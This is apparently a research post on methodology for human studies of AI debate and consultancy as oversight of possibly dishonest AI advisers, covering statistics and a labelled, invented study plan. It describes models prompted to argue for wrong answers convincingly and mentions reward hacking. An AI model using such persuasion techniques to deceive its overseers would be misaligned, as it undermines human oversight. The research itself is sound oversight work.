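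This example assumes that arguments are equally convincing whether the judge reads them alone or side by side. Another commenter objected that the purpose of debate is to compare arguments. A layperson might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and just as readily accept one that it is irrational, but a debate would make them choose between the two. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable AIs, and said that experiments would have to show when this starts to matter.

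For a fair test, the debaters would also have to choose their own answers and train on the judge's verdicts. Roger gave a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on questions about stories. The human studies described here haven't tested this, because none trained the consultant on its judges' reactions.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on how often the model happens to be right. They run each question twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once for the false one, and compare how far the judge believes it each time. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the measure is

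ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) ≈ 0.29.

A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the measure is zero. With a good model, that judge could still be more than 90% accurate.

A version based on quadratic scores was tested on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A score of zero means that honesty gives the AI no advantage, and the maximum is 2.

| Method | Advantage of honesty |
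|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions | 0.28–0.37 |

Debate does much better than consultancy but only slightly better than the judge alone. The experiment was small, and the measure depends on models arguing for false answers about as well as a deceptive model would.

When judges give plain verdicts, ordinary consultancy already measures nearly the same thing. Its accuracy is

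½ + (a − b)/2,

where a and b are again the shares of right and wrong answers that judges accept. The larger the advantage of honesty, a − b, the higher the accuracy. This is a good reason to keep the even split when the question is whether a method favours the truth. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the difference was about 20 points, which the overall score of 71% doesn't reveal. Any study can report a and b separately, and readers can then work out how its judges would do with a better or worse model.

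### Matching the comparison to the claim

The right baseline is whatever people would have if they didn't use the part of the method that a study credits with the benefit.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The method helps people judge answers | Similar people alone, with the same time and search tools |
| People and the model together beat the model | Accepting every answer the model gives |
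| The method improves on today's use of AI advice | Open consultancy |
| An opponent protects people from a dishonest adviser | Consultancy with an even split, plus the judge alone |
| The exchange between debaters helps | Both opening arguments, with no replies |
| Training with the method makes a model more honest | The same model trained with ordinary feedback |

The last claim concerns what the model learns, so it needs a different kind of experiment. For example, according to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate did less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than models trained with standard AI feedback.

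The two conditions should differ only in the oversight method. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges read a finished debate but questioned the consultant. Consultancy also had the same number of rounds as debate, with one speaker instead of two, so its judges probably read about half as much argument. The nine-point gap could therefore be partly due to the questioning or the amount of text. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiment, the advantage for honesty was far smaller when the judge could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found that questioning made little difference, so its effect may depend on the judge or the task.

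To equalise length, researchers can let a consultant write twice as much per round, as Michael and colleagues did. They can also let judges question the AI in every condition or in none. Time is harder to equalise. With a fixed limit, judges who have more to read have less time to think, and with no limit they may work longer. If the claim is that a method makes better use of judges' time, researchers can fix the total time, including reading. If the claim is only that the method leads to better judgements, they can let judges take as long as they need and report how long they took.

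Few teams can afford to recruit a group of judges for every row of the table. Deference needs no judges, though, since researchers only have to score the model's own answers against the answer key. For a new method meant for practical use, the most useful groups to recruit are probably people with a search engine and people with open consultancy, because overseers already have those alternatives.

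## How many judges and questions are enough?

Measuring the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy takes more judgements than measuring the accuracy of either one alone. With 100 judgements, an accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. If judges using another method score 74% on another 100, the margin on the difference is about 11 points, so a study of this size could easily miss a real ten-point advantage.

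### The sample size for a ten-point difference

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This probability is the p-value. The power of a study is its probability of getting a significant result when the methods really do differ by a given amount, and the usual target is 80%. If the true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of judgements needed in each condition is about

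(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgement. To distinguish 84% accuracy from 74%, a study needs about 256 judgements per condition. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, distinguishing 79% from 74% takes about 1,125 per condition.

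Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. If judges' true accuracies were 84% in debates and 74% in consultancies, a study of that size would have about a 46% chance (its power) of finding a significant difference. They did find one (p = 0.04), but their figures fit 130 correct verdicts in the debates and 71 in the consultancies, and with one fewer correct debate verdict, the p-value would have been 0.059. The 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

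Low power also makes significant results overstate the true effect on average. In a study of this size, an observed difference is significant only if it is ten points or more. If the true advantage were five points, the study would reach significance about 15% of the time, and the significant differences would average about 14 points. Even if the true advantage were ten points, the significant differences would average between 14 and 15. Because the observed ten-point difference was significant, it is more likely to be too high than too low. However, Khan and colleagues later found another ten-point advantage, which makes a very large exaggeration unlikely.

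The evidence that debates take fewer rounds is much stronger (p < 0.0001), so the same sessions can provide enough data to answer one question but not another.

### Several judgements from one person

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, so knowing whether one was right doesn't help you predict whether the others were. Judgements by the same person aren't independent if some people are better judges than others. Someone who has been right seven times in a row is probably a good judge and likely to be right again, so their eighth judgement adds less information than one from a new person would.

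The design effect is the factor by which this inflates the variance of a result. If each judge makes m judgements, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, or about eight debates per judge. Even a correlation as small as 0.05 between judgements by the same judge would increase the sample needed. It would mean that the judges' true accuracies had a standard deviation of about eight points around an average of 84%. The design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, so the 154 debates would be worth about 114 independent ones, and the requirement of 256 judgements per condition would rise to 346.

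An uneven workload makes this worse because it gives the most active judges too much influence on the result. Together, the two most accurate judges in the study handled 36 of the 154 debates. Even if everyone else judged equally often, this raises the design effect to about 1.43.

Collecting more judgements from the same judges helps less and less. If judgements by the same judge have a correlation of ρ, J judges provide at most as much information as J/ρ independent judgements, however many they make. With a correlation of 0.05, ten judges per condition provide the equivalent of at most 200 independent judgements, fewer than the 256 needed to detect a ten-point difference.

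Having the same judges use both methods recovers some or all of the loss. A good judge then raises the scores of debate and consultancy alike, and much of this cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. If r is the correlation between a judgement with one method and a judgement by the same person with the other, the design effect for the difference becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mr.

The table applies this to a study in which each judge makes eight judgements with each method they use, again with ρ = 0.05.

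| Who judges | Design effect | Judgements needed per method | Judges needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people for each method | 1.35 | 346 | 88 |
| The same people, r = 0.025 | 1.15 | 294 | 37 |
| The same people, r = 0.05 | 0.95 | 243 | 31 |

In the last row, someone who is good at judging debates is just as good at judging consultancies, so the loss disappears. That may be too optimistic, since catching out a lone consultant takes some skills that judging a debate doesn't. Most studies should probably plan for something like the middle row.

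### Four hundred answers to a hundred questions

Questions need the same treatment as judges, because several people will get a question right or wrong together if it is easy or has a misleading option. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the four participants on each task all answered the same 100 questions with the model's help and the same other 100 without it. The resulting 400 answers per condition aren't independent. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the 400 answers would provide about as much information as 211 independent ones.

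Bowman and colleagues' results table doesn't give confidence intervals. In the worst case, the four participants were always right or wrong together, so there were only 100 independent results per condition. The benefit of the model's help on MMLU was 18.2 points, and its margin of error would then be about 13 points. Participants' lead over the best-prompted model was 9.8 points, with a margin of about eight. Both differences are larger than their margins of error, though the second only narrowly. Neither calculation accounts for differences between people, which four participants are too few to measure. It is somewhat reassuring that all four scored above 71% with the model's help on both tasks.

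Recchia and colleagues' second study shows how much questions can differ. The researchers modelled the log-odds that 97 of the 106 participants gave to the right answer on each of 48 questions, leaving out nine who hadn't described their experience of the subjects. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and only 0.29 between people. The researchers could therefore have learned a lot more about legal, medical and Lojban questions in general by adding a hundred questions, but little more by adding a hundred people.

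Differences in question difficulty affect a comparison between two methods less if both use the same questions, because the difficulty then cancels out, just as judges' skill does when the same judges use both methods. Both of Recchia and colleagues' main groups answered the same 48 questions, and their average scores were 73% and 74%, with a margin of error of about two points on the difference. That rules out a benefit of more than a point or so from the AI's research guidance on those questions. It is much weaker evidence about new questions, where the guidance might be better or worse.

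When several judges share questions and each judge answers several, the two kinds of correlation add up. The design effect is then roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ + (k − 1)s,

where k is the number of judges per question and s is the correlation between their answers to it. Suppose 40 judges make eight judgements each with one method, with ρ = 0.05 and s = 0.1. If they share 80 questions, so that four people answer each one, their 320 judgements are worth about 194 independent ones. If every judgement is on a different question, they are worth about 237. Good questions are expensive to write and check, but some of that money would otherwise go on extra judges.

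### How Michael and colleagues checked their result

Michael and colleagues knew that their sessions weren't independent. They drew several questions from each story, sometimes held more than one debate on a question, and had a changing group of participants. An appendix to their paper reports two checks.

The first check was whether particular stories or questions decided the outcome. If some stories made judges succeed and others made them fail, results would vary much less within a story than overall, but the variances were similar. For debates, the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories or within questions. For consultancies, it was 0.20 overall, 0.19 within stories and 0.21 within questions. These estimates are rough because there were only two or three debates per story, but having so few also limits how much correlated results could add to the uncertainty. With about 1.45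 debates per question, even a correlation of 0.2 between debates on the same question would give a design effect of only about 1.09.

The other check used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each method while allowing judges to differ in skill. In this model, a typical judge is right about 86% of the time in debates and 75% in consultancies. Debate's advantage is still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487), so adjusting for who judged changed the result very little. The model doesn't adjust for differences between questions or for the date of each session.

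The variances in the same model imply that verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of roughly 0.03 in debates and 0.09 in consultancies, so the 0.05 used above is a reasonable guess for planning. Judges differed far more when GPT-4 was the consultant, with a correlation of almost 0.3. At that level, the 76 sessions would provide no more information than about 40 independent ones. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4, but even if all the sessions had been independent, the confidence interval would run from a 15-point disadvantage for debate to an 11-point advantage. The result is therefore compatible with debate being as useful with GPT-4 as it was with human debaters.

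### What ten trials can show

In each of the abandoned New York University pilots, judges were right in eight of the ten debates. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 44% to 97%, so the judges could have been guessing or nearly perfect. Even ten correct verdicts out of ten, as in the first pilot's consultancies, are compatible with a true accuracy of 69%.

A comparison between two groups of ten is even weaker. The difference between eight and ten correct has a p-value of 0.47. For the debate score to be significantly worse than a perfect score in consultancy, judges would have had to get at least five of the ten debates wrong. Only five people did all the judging in these sessions, so the twenty verdicts in each pilot weren't fully independent.

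Ten trials can still reveal that a procedure is broken, as they did when every dishonest consultant failed, but they shouldn't determine the size of the main study. A team whose judges are correct in nine of ten debates and six of ten consultancies might plan for a 30-point difference, for which the formula gives only about 29 judgements per condition. If the true difference were ten points, a study of that size would detect it less than a fifth of the time. It is better to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter to someone choosing between the methods.

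### A rise with debate and no rise with consultancy

Carro and colleagues found that judges became significantly more accurate with debate (p = 0.028) but not with consultancy. This doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy, which would require a test that compares the two groups directly.

Carro and colleagues describe tests for comparing conditions, but for individual human judges they report only a comparison between their two kinds of debate, one of which was followed by a question about a related claim. The comparison between debate and consultancy can be calculated from the published percentages. After the exchange, 53 of 92 judges (57.6%) were right in the debate group and 39 of 80 (48.8%) in the consultancy group. Chance could easily produce such a difference (p ≈ 0.25), and the confidence interval for debate's advantage runs from −6 to 24 points.

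Comparing how much each group changed gives a more favourable result. With debate, 19 judges switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. With consultancy, 16 switched to it and 18 switched away. The difference between these patterns has a p-value of about 0.04 before any correction for the number of tests. Carro and colleagues corrected their own p-values because each extra test is another opportunity for a false positive. They used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which raises p-values according to how many tests are in the set. The rise with debate was still significant after this correction, with its p-value going from about 0.003 to 0.028, but a result that starts at 0.04 probably wouldn't be.

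Separating people by their first answer also takes account of the debate group's low starting score.

| | Started right and switched | Started wrong and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

People who started with the right answer switched much less often than those who started with the wrong one. If the debates had merely shaken their confidence and made them guess, both groups would have switched about equally often, so guessing can't explain the whole rise. Debate and consultancy differ mainly in the left-hand column. Judges corrected wrong answers at similar rates with both methods, but they were four times as likely to abandon a right answer after consultancy, which makes sense when half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. This difference is the strongest sign in the data that debate does better,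 but the comparison was chosen after the results were known, so another study would have to confirm it.

Carro and colleagues calculated their sample size beforehand. They aimed to detect an interaction, in which the method's effect depends on judges' initial beliefs, and assumed a conventional "medium" effect. This gave a minimum of 200 people across ten groups, or 40 per method, and they ended up with about twice that in both the debate and consultancy conditions. But for right-or-wrong answers, a medium effect means that group averages typically deviate by about 12 points, which is optimistic. With 92 and 80 judges, the study had 80% power to detect a difference between debate and consultancy only if it was at least about 21 points. Detecting a difference between 57.6% and 48.8% would take about 500 judges per condition.

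The same caution applies when a study finds no clear difference. Carro and colleagues take judges' similar scores on debated and related claims as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over. But their confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could carry over completely or disappear.

### When the model is almost always right

A more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes for an oversight method to prevent. The table shows how many independent judgements per condition a study needs to detect a method that halves the number of mistakes.

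| Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Judgements needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 196 |
| 90% | 95% | 432 |
| 95% | 97.5% | About 900 |

A study has to be about twice as large each time the starting number of mistakes halves. If a model is right 95% of the time, only about 45 of 900 judgements will be on questions it got wrong, and those 45 provide nearly all the evidence about whether judges can catch its mistakes.

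A study needs fewer judgements to show that judges catch a model's mistakes if it includes more questions that the model gets wrong. With 60 such questions per condition, it could easily distinguish judges who catch half of the mistakes from judges who catch a fifth. But it also has to measure how often judges reject right answers, which affects overall accuracy more when the model is accurate. If the model is right 95% of the time, judges who catch half of its mistakes gain 2.5 points of accuracy, but they lose the same amount if they reject about 2.6% of its right answers. A study would need hundreds of judgements on right answers to measure such a small rate, so including more of the model's mistakes doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed to show that judges do better overall than they would by always accepting the model's answer.

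Judges may also become more suspicious when they notice that the model is often wrong. Researchers can't assume that the rates from a study where the model fails half the time would hold for a model that fails one time in twenty.

### Running the study on invented data

Power is awkward to calculate by formula when judges differ in skill, questions differ in difficulty, workloads are unequal and some judges drop out, but simulation can handle all of these. Researchers write a short program that simulates the judges and questions, gives debate a true advantage of, say, ten points, and generates a right or wrong verdict for every planned session. They analyse the simulated data exactly as they plan to analyse the real data and record whether the result is significant. They repeat this a thousand times, and the share of significant results estimates the study's power. When they rerun the simulation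 with no true advantage, about 5% of the results should be significant. If 12% are, the analysis is treating related judgements as independent.

Recchia and colleagues used simulation to plan their second study. They estimated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give 90% power to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, or four more correct answers per person.

Simulation can also reveal that the planned analysis won't work. For their first study, Recchia and colleagues planned mixed models with terms for each participant, each question, the topic and two tests of reasoning. Several of these models failed to converge (the software couldn't find stable estimates) or produced a "singular fit", which usually means that some source of variation was estimated as zero. The likely cause is that there were too few answers per question. Each of the 192 participants answered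 four questions from a pool of 192, so each question had only about four answers. The researchers reported both the planned models and simpler ones without the extra terms, which ignore the fact that each participant gave four answers. Where the full models worked, the same results were significant as in the simpler ones, but both of the full models for accuracy failed.

A mixed model can converge and still overstate the evidence. In the second study, people who received the AI's research guidance improved slightly less than people who didn't. The p-value was 0.09 when Recchia and colleagues averaged each person's improvement and compared the two groups, but 0.010 in their mixed model, even though the estimated effect was nearly the same. The model allowed people to differ in how high their probabilities were, but not in how much they improved, so it probably treated one person's 48 improvements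 as more independent than they were. The researchers had chosen the simpler comparison as their primary analysis beforehand, and it also seems the safer guide here.

### Decisions to fix in advance

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before they see the results. Without this, a team can try several reasonable analyses and report the one that worked, often without realising it. Recchia and colleagues preregistered both studies. They tested eight hypotheses in the first and cut the number to three in the second, partly to reduce the risk of false positives. They also fixed small decisions in advance that could change a close result. They counted an answer at exactly 50% as half right. They raised probabilities below 1% to 1% and lowered those above 99% to 99%, because log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. For the second study, they also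 specified when they would switch to a simpler model.

A preregistration can be useful even if it contains mistakes. The preregistered plan for the first study had logical errors, and Recchia and colleagues corrected them and listed the changes, so readers can judge whether each change was innocent.

Fixing the sample size in advance matters because results fluctuate as data come in. Recchia and colleagues recruited people for their second study in two waves, as planned. In the first wave, people with the AI's guidance were accurate 72% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it, and the p-value was 0.027. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported that the guidance did harm. With all 106 people, the p-value was 0.19. The instructions and payments also changed between the waves, so chance may not be the only reason the result changed, but stopping as soon as a result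 is significant makes false positives more likely. When there is no real difference, a team that tests its data five times at equal intervals and stops once the p-value falls below 0.05 will still find one about 14% of the time.

Michael and colleagues say they collected as much data as engineering, availability and foresight allowed. This is understandable for a study that took nearly a year, but a stopping point fixed in advance would have made a p-value of 0.04 more convincing.

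The plan should also include rules for excluding judges, and these should depend as little as possible on what happens after judges start using their assigned method. Carro and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, and in some cases also removed people at random to balance those with correct and mistaken beliefs. Random removal only reduces the sample size. But the attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so a more tiring method could have lost more of its less attentive judges and looked better as a result. Researchers can avoid this by checking attention before judges see which method they have, or can at least report the results with everyone included.

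Studies also have to recruit extra judges to allow for exclusions. At the exclusion rate in Carro and colleagues' study, a team that needs 500 usable judges per condition has to recruit about 680.

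## What does checking a plan before recruitment look like?

The following plan, including its pilot results and prices, is invented for illustration. A team wants to know whether debate protects people from a dishonest AI better than consultancy does. Twelve crowd workers will judge the same 20 MMLU questions, each cut down to two options. Each worker will judge ten questions by debate and ten by consultancy, with a current model arguing every side, and will receive a flat $60 for about three and a half hours. If the recruitment site adds a fee of one third of that pay, the study will cost $960 and produce 240 judgements.

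The team reviews the plan in the order that saves the most money. It starts with the expertise gap, because if that check fails, the team has to replace the questions, which every later check depends on. It checks the sample size last, although the calculation costs nothing, because the sample size depends on what the other checks find.

### The expertise gap

The model answers 40 MMLU questions, and five workers answer the same questions without help for $10 each. The team will stop if the workers score above 60%, or if the model agrees with the answer key about as often as experts would.

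The workers score 68%, which is what they would score on average if they knew 36% of the answers and guessed between two options on the rest. The model disagrees with the answer key on 8% of the questions, but about 6.5% of MMLU's answers may be wrong, so many of the model's apparent mistakes could be errors in the key.

The team therefore needs new questions. It asks an insurance specialist to write fictional policies of about 20 pages, with several questions on each. One question is whether a policy covers a laptop stolen from a locked car at two in the morning. One clause covers theft from locked cars, but a definition 14 pages later excludes thefts at night. The debaters can read the policy and the judge can't, and software verifies their quotations. A second specialist answers every question without seeing the answer key, and the team drops any question the two specialists disagree on.

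Nobody can look up these policies, and no model has seen them in training. However, what the judges now lack is a text, so a good result will be weaker evidence about judges who lack knowledge or reasoning skill. Each policy costs $330 in specialists' time. The team orders five and will buy the other 20 only if the next checks succeed.

### The dishonest side

Before paying any judges, the team generates 40 consultancies in which the model defends the wrong answer and another copy of the model asks the judge's questions. The team then reads all 40. Khan and colleagues recommend this in their advice on planning debate experiments. They suggest that researchers judge some exchanges themselves without knowing the answer, to see how persuasive the dishonest side is and find problems such as repeated quotations.

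They also warn against choosing prompts by how accurate the judges are, because a model that always confesses when it is wrong would produce 100% accuracy but make the experiment useless. They prefer the prompt that makes a model most persuasive across both sides of the same questions. Small changes to a prompt can matter. Rewording part of their consultant's prompt made it concede on an extra 3% of questions. They also found MMLU a poor choice for debate, partly because models struggled to argue convincingly for its wrong answers and often conceded.

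The team will stop if the model refuses, switches sides or concedes in more than two of the 40 consultancies. The model does so in 11, so the team tries a different one, which concedes once.

Twenty new workers then do four consultancies each, for a total of 40 with an honest consultant and 40 with a dishonest one. The team will stop if fewer than 12 of the dishonest consultants succeed, or if judges do no better with an honest consultant than alone. Fifteen dishonest consultants succeed, and judges are right in 33 of the 40 honest consultancies. If the test had failed, the team would have looked for more tempting wrong answers or hired people to argue for them.

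### Leaks

Ten workers answer the 20 questions on the first five policies without seeing any arguments and score 53%, below the 60% at which the team would stop. But a simple classifier using only surface features identifies the honest side in 66% of 200 new debates, because dishonest statements tend to be longer. The team stops the study until it has fixed this problem. Khan and colleagues had a similar problem with uneven lengths, so they asked for 100 words and rejected statements shorter than 70 or longer than 150. When the team applies the same rule, the classifier's score falls to 54%.

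Using the same prompt for the honest and dishonest sides avoids two problems. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports large differences in style or formatting whenever the two sides had different prompts. When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest side tips on deception, judges became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending a wrong answer.

### The comparison and the judges' effort

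To check the comparison, the team writes the sentence it hopes to publish and lists the groups required to support it. To claim that "an opponent protects people from a dishonest adviser", the team needs a consultancy group with an even split of right and wrong answers, and a record of how judges do alone. The original plan has no such record, so it can't go ahead as written. The team adds a question asking for the judge's probability before each exchange. It also lets consultants write twice as much per round as debaters, since debate might otherwise win only because its transcripts are longer. Khan and colleagues used a whole pilot round to check for this.

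The flat fee is also a problem, because a worker who guesses earns the same $60 in a fraction of the time. To measure attention, the team also has each worker in the consultancy pilot judge two easy exchanges, one debate and one consultancy. The team will stop if workers judge fewer than 17 of the 20 easy debates correctly, or fewer than 17 of the 20 easy consultancies.

The revised plan replaces the flat fee with $20 an hour plus $10 for every correct answer beyond half. In a main study with eight questions per judge, a judge who guesses can expect a bonus of about $5.50, while one who tries and is right 80% of the time can expect $24, about $18.50 more. If the plan instead paid the same amount for every correct answer, and the 80% judge still expected $24, a guesser could expect $15, so trying would add only $9.

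### The number of judgements

Suppose judges' true accuracy is 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. With 120 judgements per method, the original plan has about 37% power to detect this difference, below the 80% the team requires before recruiting. This calculation assumes the same correlations between one judge's verdicts as in the previous section, and a correlation between verdicts on the same question of 0.1 within a method and 0.05 across methods.

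The final plan has 80 judges and 80 questions. Each judge does four debates and four consultancies, and each question appears four times with each method. This gives 320 judgements per method and statistical power of about 83%.

### Where one remedy undoes another

Under the same assumptions, the team could have used only 40 judges by giving each one eight debates and eight consultancies. But judges who see many exchanges learn how the model lies, as the quiz takers in Liu, Salvi and colleagues' study seem to have done. With four of each, the team needs at least 74 judges, which adds about $700 for screening and easy items. With one of each, it would need 275 judges and spend another $4,200. Four seems a reasonable compromise, though the result will apply to people with little practice.

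Harder questions make judges more dependent on the AI, but they also lead the honest side to make mistakes, as the code team found in its second pilot. The insurance questions avoid this because they are hard only for people who can't see the policy. A model that reads all 20 pages can easily find the exclusion. However, these questions test a narrower kind of gap between judge and AI, one that comes from access to the policy.

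Screening can also undermine the result. If the team removed everyone who was good at spotting evasive answers, debate would have more mistakes to prevent, but the results would no longer apply to ordinary people. The team decides to exclude only people who misunderstand the instructions or fail an attention check, and to do so before they learn which method comes first. People who have worked in insurance stay in, and the team will report their results separately.

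The hardest conflict concerns how often the AI is wrong. An even split gives the team 160 dishonest consultancies out of 320, but it removes the temptation to defer that judges would feel with a model that is almost always right. If the model chose its own side and read the policies correctly 95% of the time, 320 consultancies would contain only 16 mistakes. Getting 160 mistakes would take 3,200 consultancies and cost roughly $35,000. The team keeps the even split and makes no claim about deference.

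### What a pilot can show

Pilots are good at revealing frequent or obvious problems. If a model refuses to argue, that will be clear within a few sessions. If judges in a pilot are right in 19 of 20 consultancies, debate has little room to improve their accuracy. Confusing instructions also show up quickly, as when Khan and colleagues' trainees misunderstood the scoring rule.

A pilot is too small to measure the size of an effect. With 40 judgements per method, the margin of error on the difference between debate and consultancy is about 19 points, so debate could look worse even if it is ten points better. A team that sees a promising difference may also be tempted to keep changing the design until debate comes out ahead. The pilot in the insurance study contains no ordinary debates, so the team can't adjust the design in this way.

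Khan and colleagues put far more work into pilots than most teams could manage. Over five weeks they ran seven small experiments with 2,362 judgements in total, compared with 953 in the main test. They varied the model, the prompts and the length of the arguments, and debate beat consultancy in every round that included both. Since the result held across these changes, it probably didn't depend on a particular prompt.

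They also asked the judges for feedback, and 16 of the 21 replied. Most said they relied mainly on quotations, and none said they usually decided after the first round. Such feedback takes almost no effort to collect and can reveal a bad setup, although people don't always know what persuaded them.

Pilots use up questions. In Khan and colleagues' study, no judge could see a story twice, so the seven pilot rounds took 144 questions and the main test only 47. A team that recruits new judges for the main study can reuse its pilot questions, but it will then be measuring the result on the same questions it used to tune its prompts. The insurance team keeps the five pilot policies out of the main study.

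### Can language models find the flaws first?

Language-model judges are cheap and fast, which is why Kenton and colleagues used them in a study with about 5 million model calls. They can also judge the same question many times without remembering it. But they may not fail on the same questions as human judges.

Khan and colleagues gave both kinds of judge questions about hidden stories.

| Accuracy | People | Language model | 
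|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After debate | 88% | 76% |

The model ranked the methods in the same order as people did, but it put debate 22 points ahead of consultancy rather than 10. A team that planned its study around the model's figure would recruit far too few people.

Carro and colleagues found that debate can even move the accuracy of human and model judges in opposite directions. Among people who held a mistaken belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% before the debate to 44% afterwards. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the same kind of belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%, so the direction also depends on which model plays the judge. The researchers instructed the models both to respond from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave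 strong reasons. They acknowledge that the models may have treated these instructions as contradictory.

A good judge model can often answer the questions without help, and instructions of this kind are an attempt to solve that problem. The code team's author considered an automated judge but thought it would have to imitate a smart person who knows nothing about programming, which is difficult for a model that can program. The fictional insurance policies remove this problem because no model could have learned their contents beforehand.

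Model judges differ from people in other ways. Khan and colleagues' model judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified. They also favoured answers in certain positions. GPT-4 Turbo could reverse its verdict when the answers swapped places and still be more than 98% confident. People who read a debate showed little such bias. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested 23 models on debate speeches, reports that even the strongest gave systematically lower scores than people did, though they often agreed with people about which speeches were better. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly.

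Research on simulated participants in other fields reaches similar conclusions. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated people recovered the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments, and they recommend simulation for choosing which treatments to test on people. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, also reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied from model to model. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also raises the concern that models give substantially different answers from one another.

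Predicting the correct direction of an effect is less impressive if models also find effects that don't exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison of simulations with 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant simulated result would be no evidence that people would show the effect.

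Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulations suit exploration, such as finding a confusing task or choosing between designs, and that confirming an effect requires human data. They also describe ways to combine a small human sample with many model predictions and correct for the model's bias. This could reduce the number of human judgements needed in the main study, but only if the model predicts individual verdicts well. With a correlation of 0.3 between the model's verdicts and people's, the reduction would be at most about 9%.

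*UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) ignores the simulated answers, so their accuracy doesn't matter. The system creates 50 fictional participants and records how each reasons about a question before answering it. Another model then looks for signs that they understood the question differently. A question that people can read in two ways is defective even if a fictional participant exposed the problem. One survey question asked how often people had encountered AI-made content in the past month. Some simulated participants answered according to how good they thought they were at recognising it, so the question mixed up exposure and skill.

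The system found more new and useful problems than small human pilots or a direct critique of the design did, and 12 researchers who tried it on their own studies found it helpful. But its output can be long. In the paper's worked example, it listed 71 errors and 17 missed opportunities, all of medium or high severity. The evidence is about the quality of the criticisms, so acting on them may make little difference to a study's results.

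The insurance team could use this method on its instructions. If a question asks whether the insurer "should pay", some readers may judge what is fair instead of what the policy covers. The team could also have model judges read a few hundred exchanges in both orders to look for concessions, broken quotations and strange formatting. It should count a flaw only if a researcher can confirm it by reading the exchange, and it shouldn't use the model judges' accuracy to decide whether to go ahead with the study.

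### The revised plan

The team buys the remaining 20 policies and repeats the test without arguments on their 80 questions. It then screens 110 people to get 80 judges, which allows for exclusions at the rate in Carro and colleagues' study. Each judge sees eight questions from eight different policies, four with each method, plus two easy exchanges. Judges don't learn whether they were right until the end.

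Every judge gets a freshly generated exchange, so one unusually good debate can't sway every judge who answers that question. A random draw decides whether each consultant is honest. Khan and colleagues did this because a judge who knew that exactly half of the consultants were lying could start to guess which of the remaining ones were honest. They then calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two, so that an uneven draw wouldn't distort the result.

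The main study produces 640 judgements, not counting the easy ones. The costs assume that specialists earn $60 an hour and that each exchange takes a judge ten minutes. The judges' pay of $20 an hour is within the range in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where average hourly pay varied from £10.40 to £19.63.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 25 policies with 100 questions, checked by a second specialist | $8,250 |
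| Tests without arguments | $200 |
| Pilot with 20 judges, including bonuses | $660 |
| Screening 110 people for 20 minutes | $730 |
| 80 judges for 100 minutes | $2,670 |
| Bonuses in the main study | $1,870 |
| Recruitment site's fee | $2,040 |
| Use of AI models | $1,000 |
| Total | $17,420 |

This is about 18 times the cost of the original plan, and almost half of it goes on questions with reliable answers. The team could save most of that by using the published science-fiction stories, but it would then largely repeat what Khan and colleagues did. If the dishonest consultants had failed their test, the team could have stopped after spending less than $3,000.
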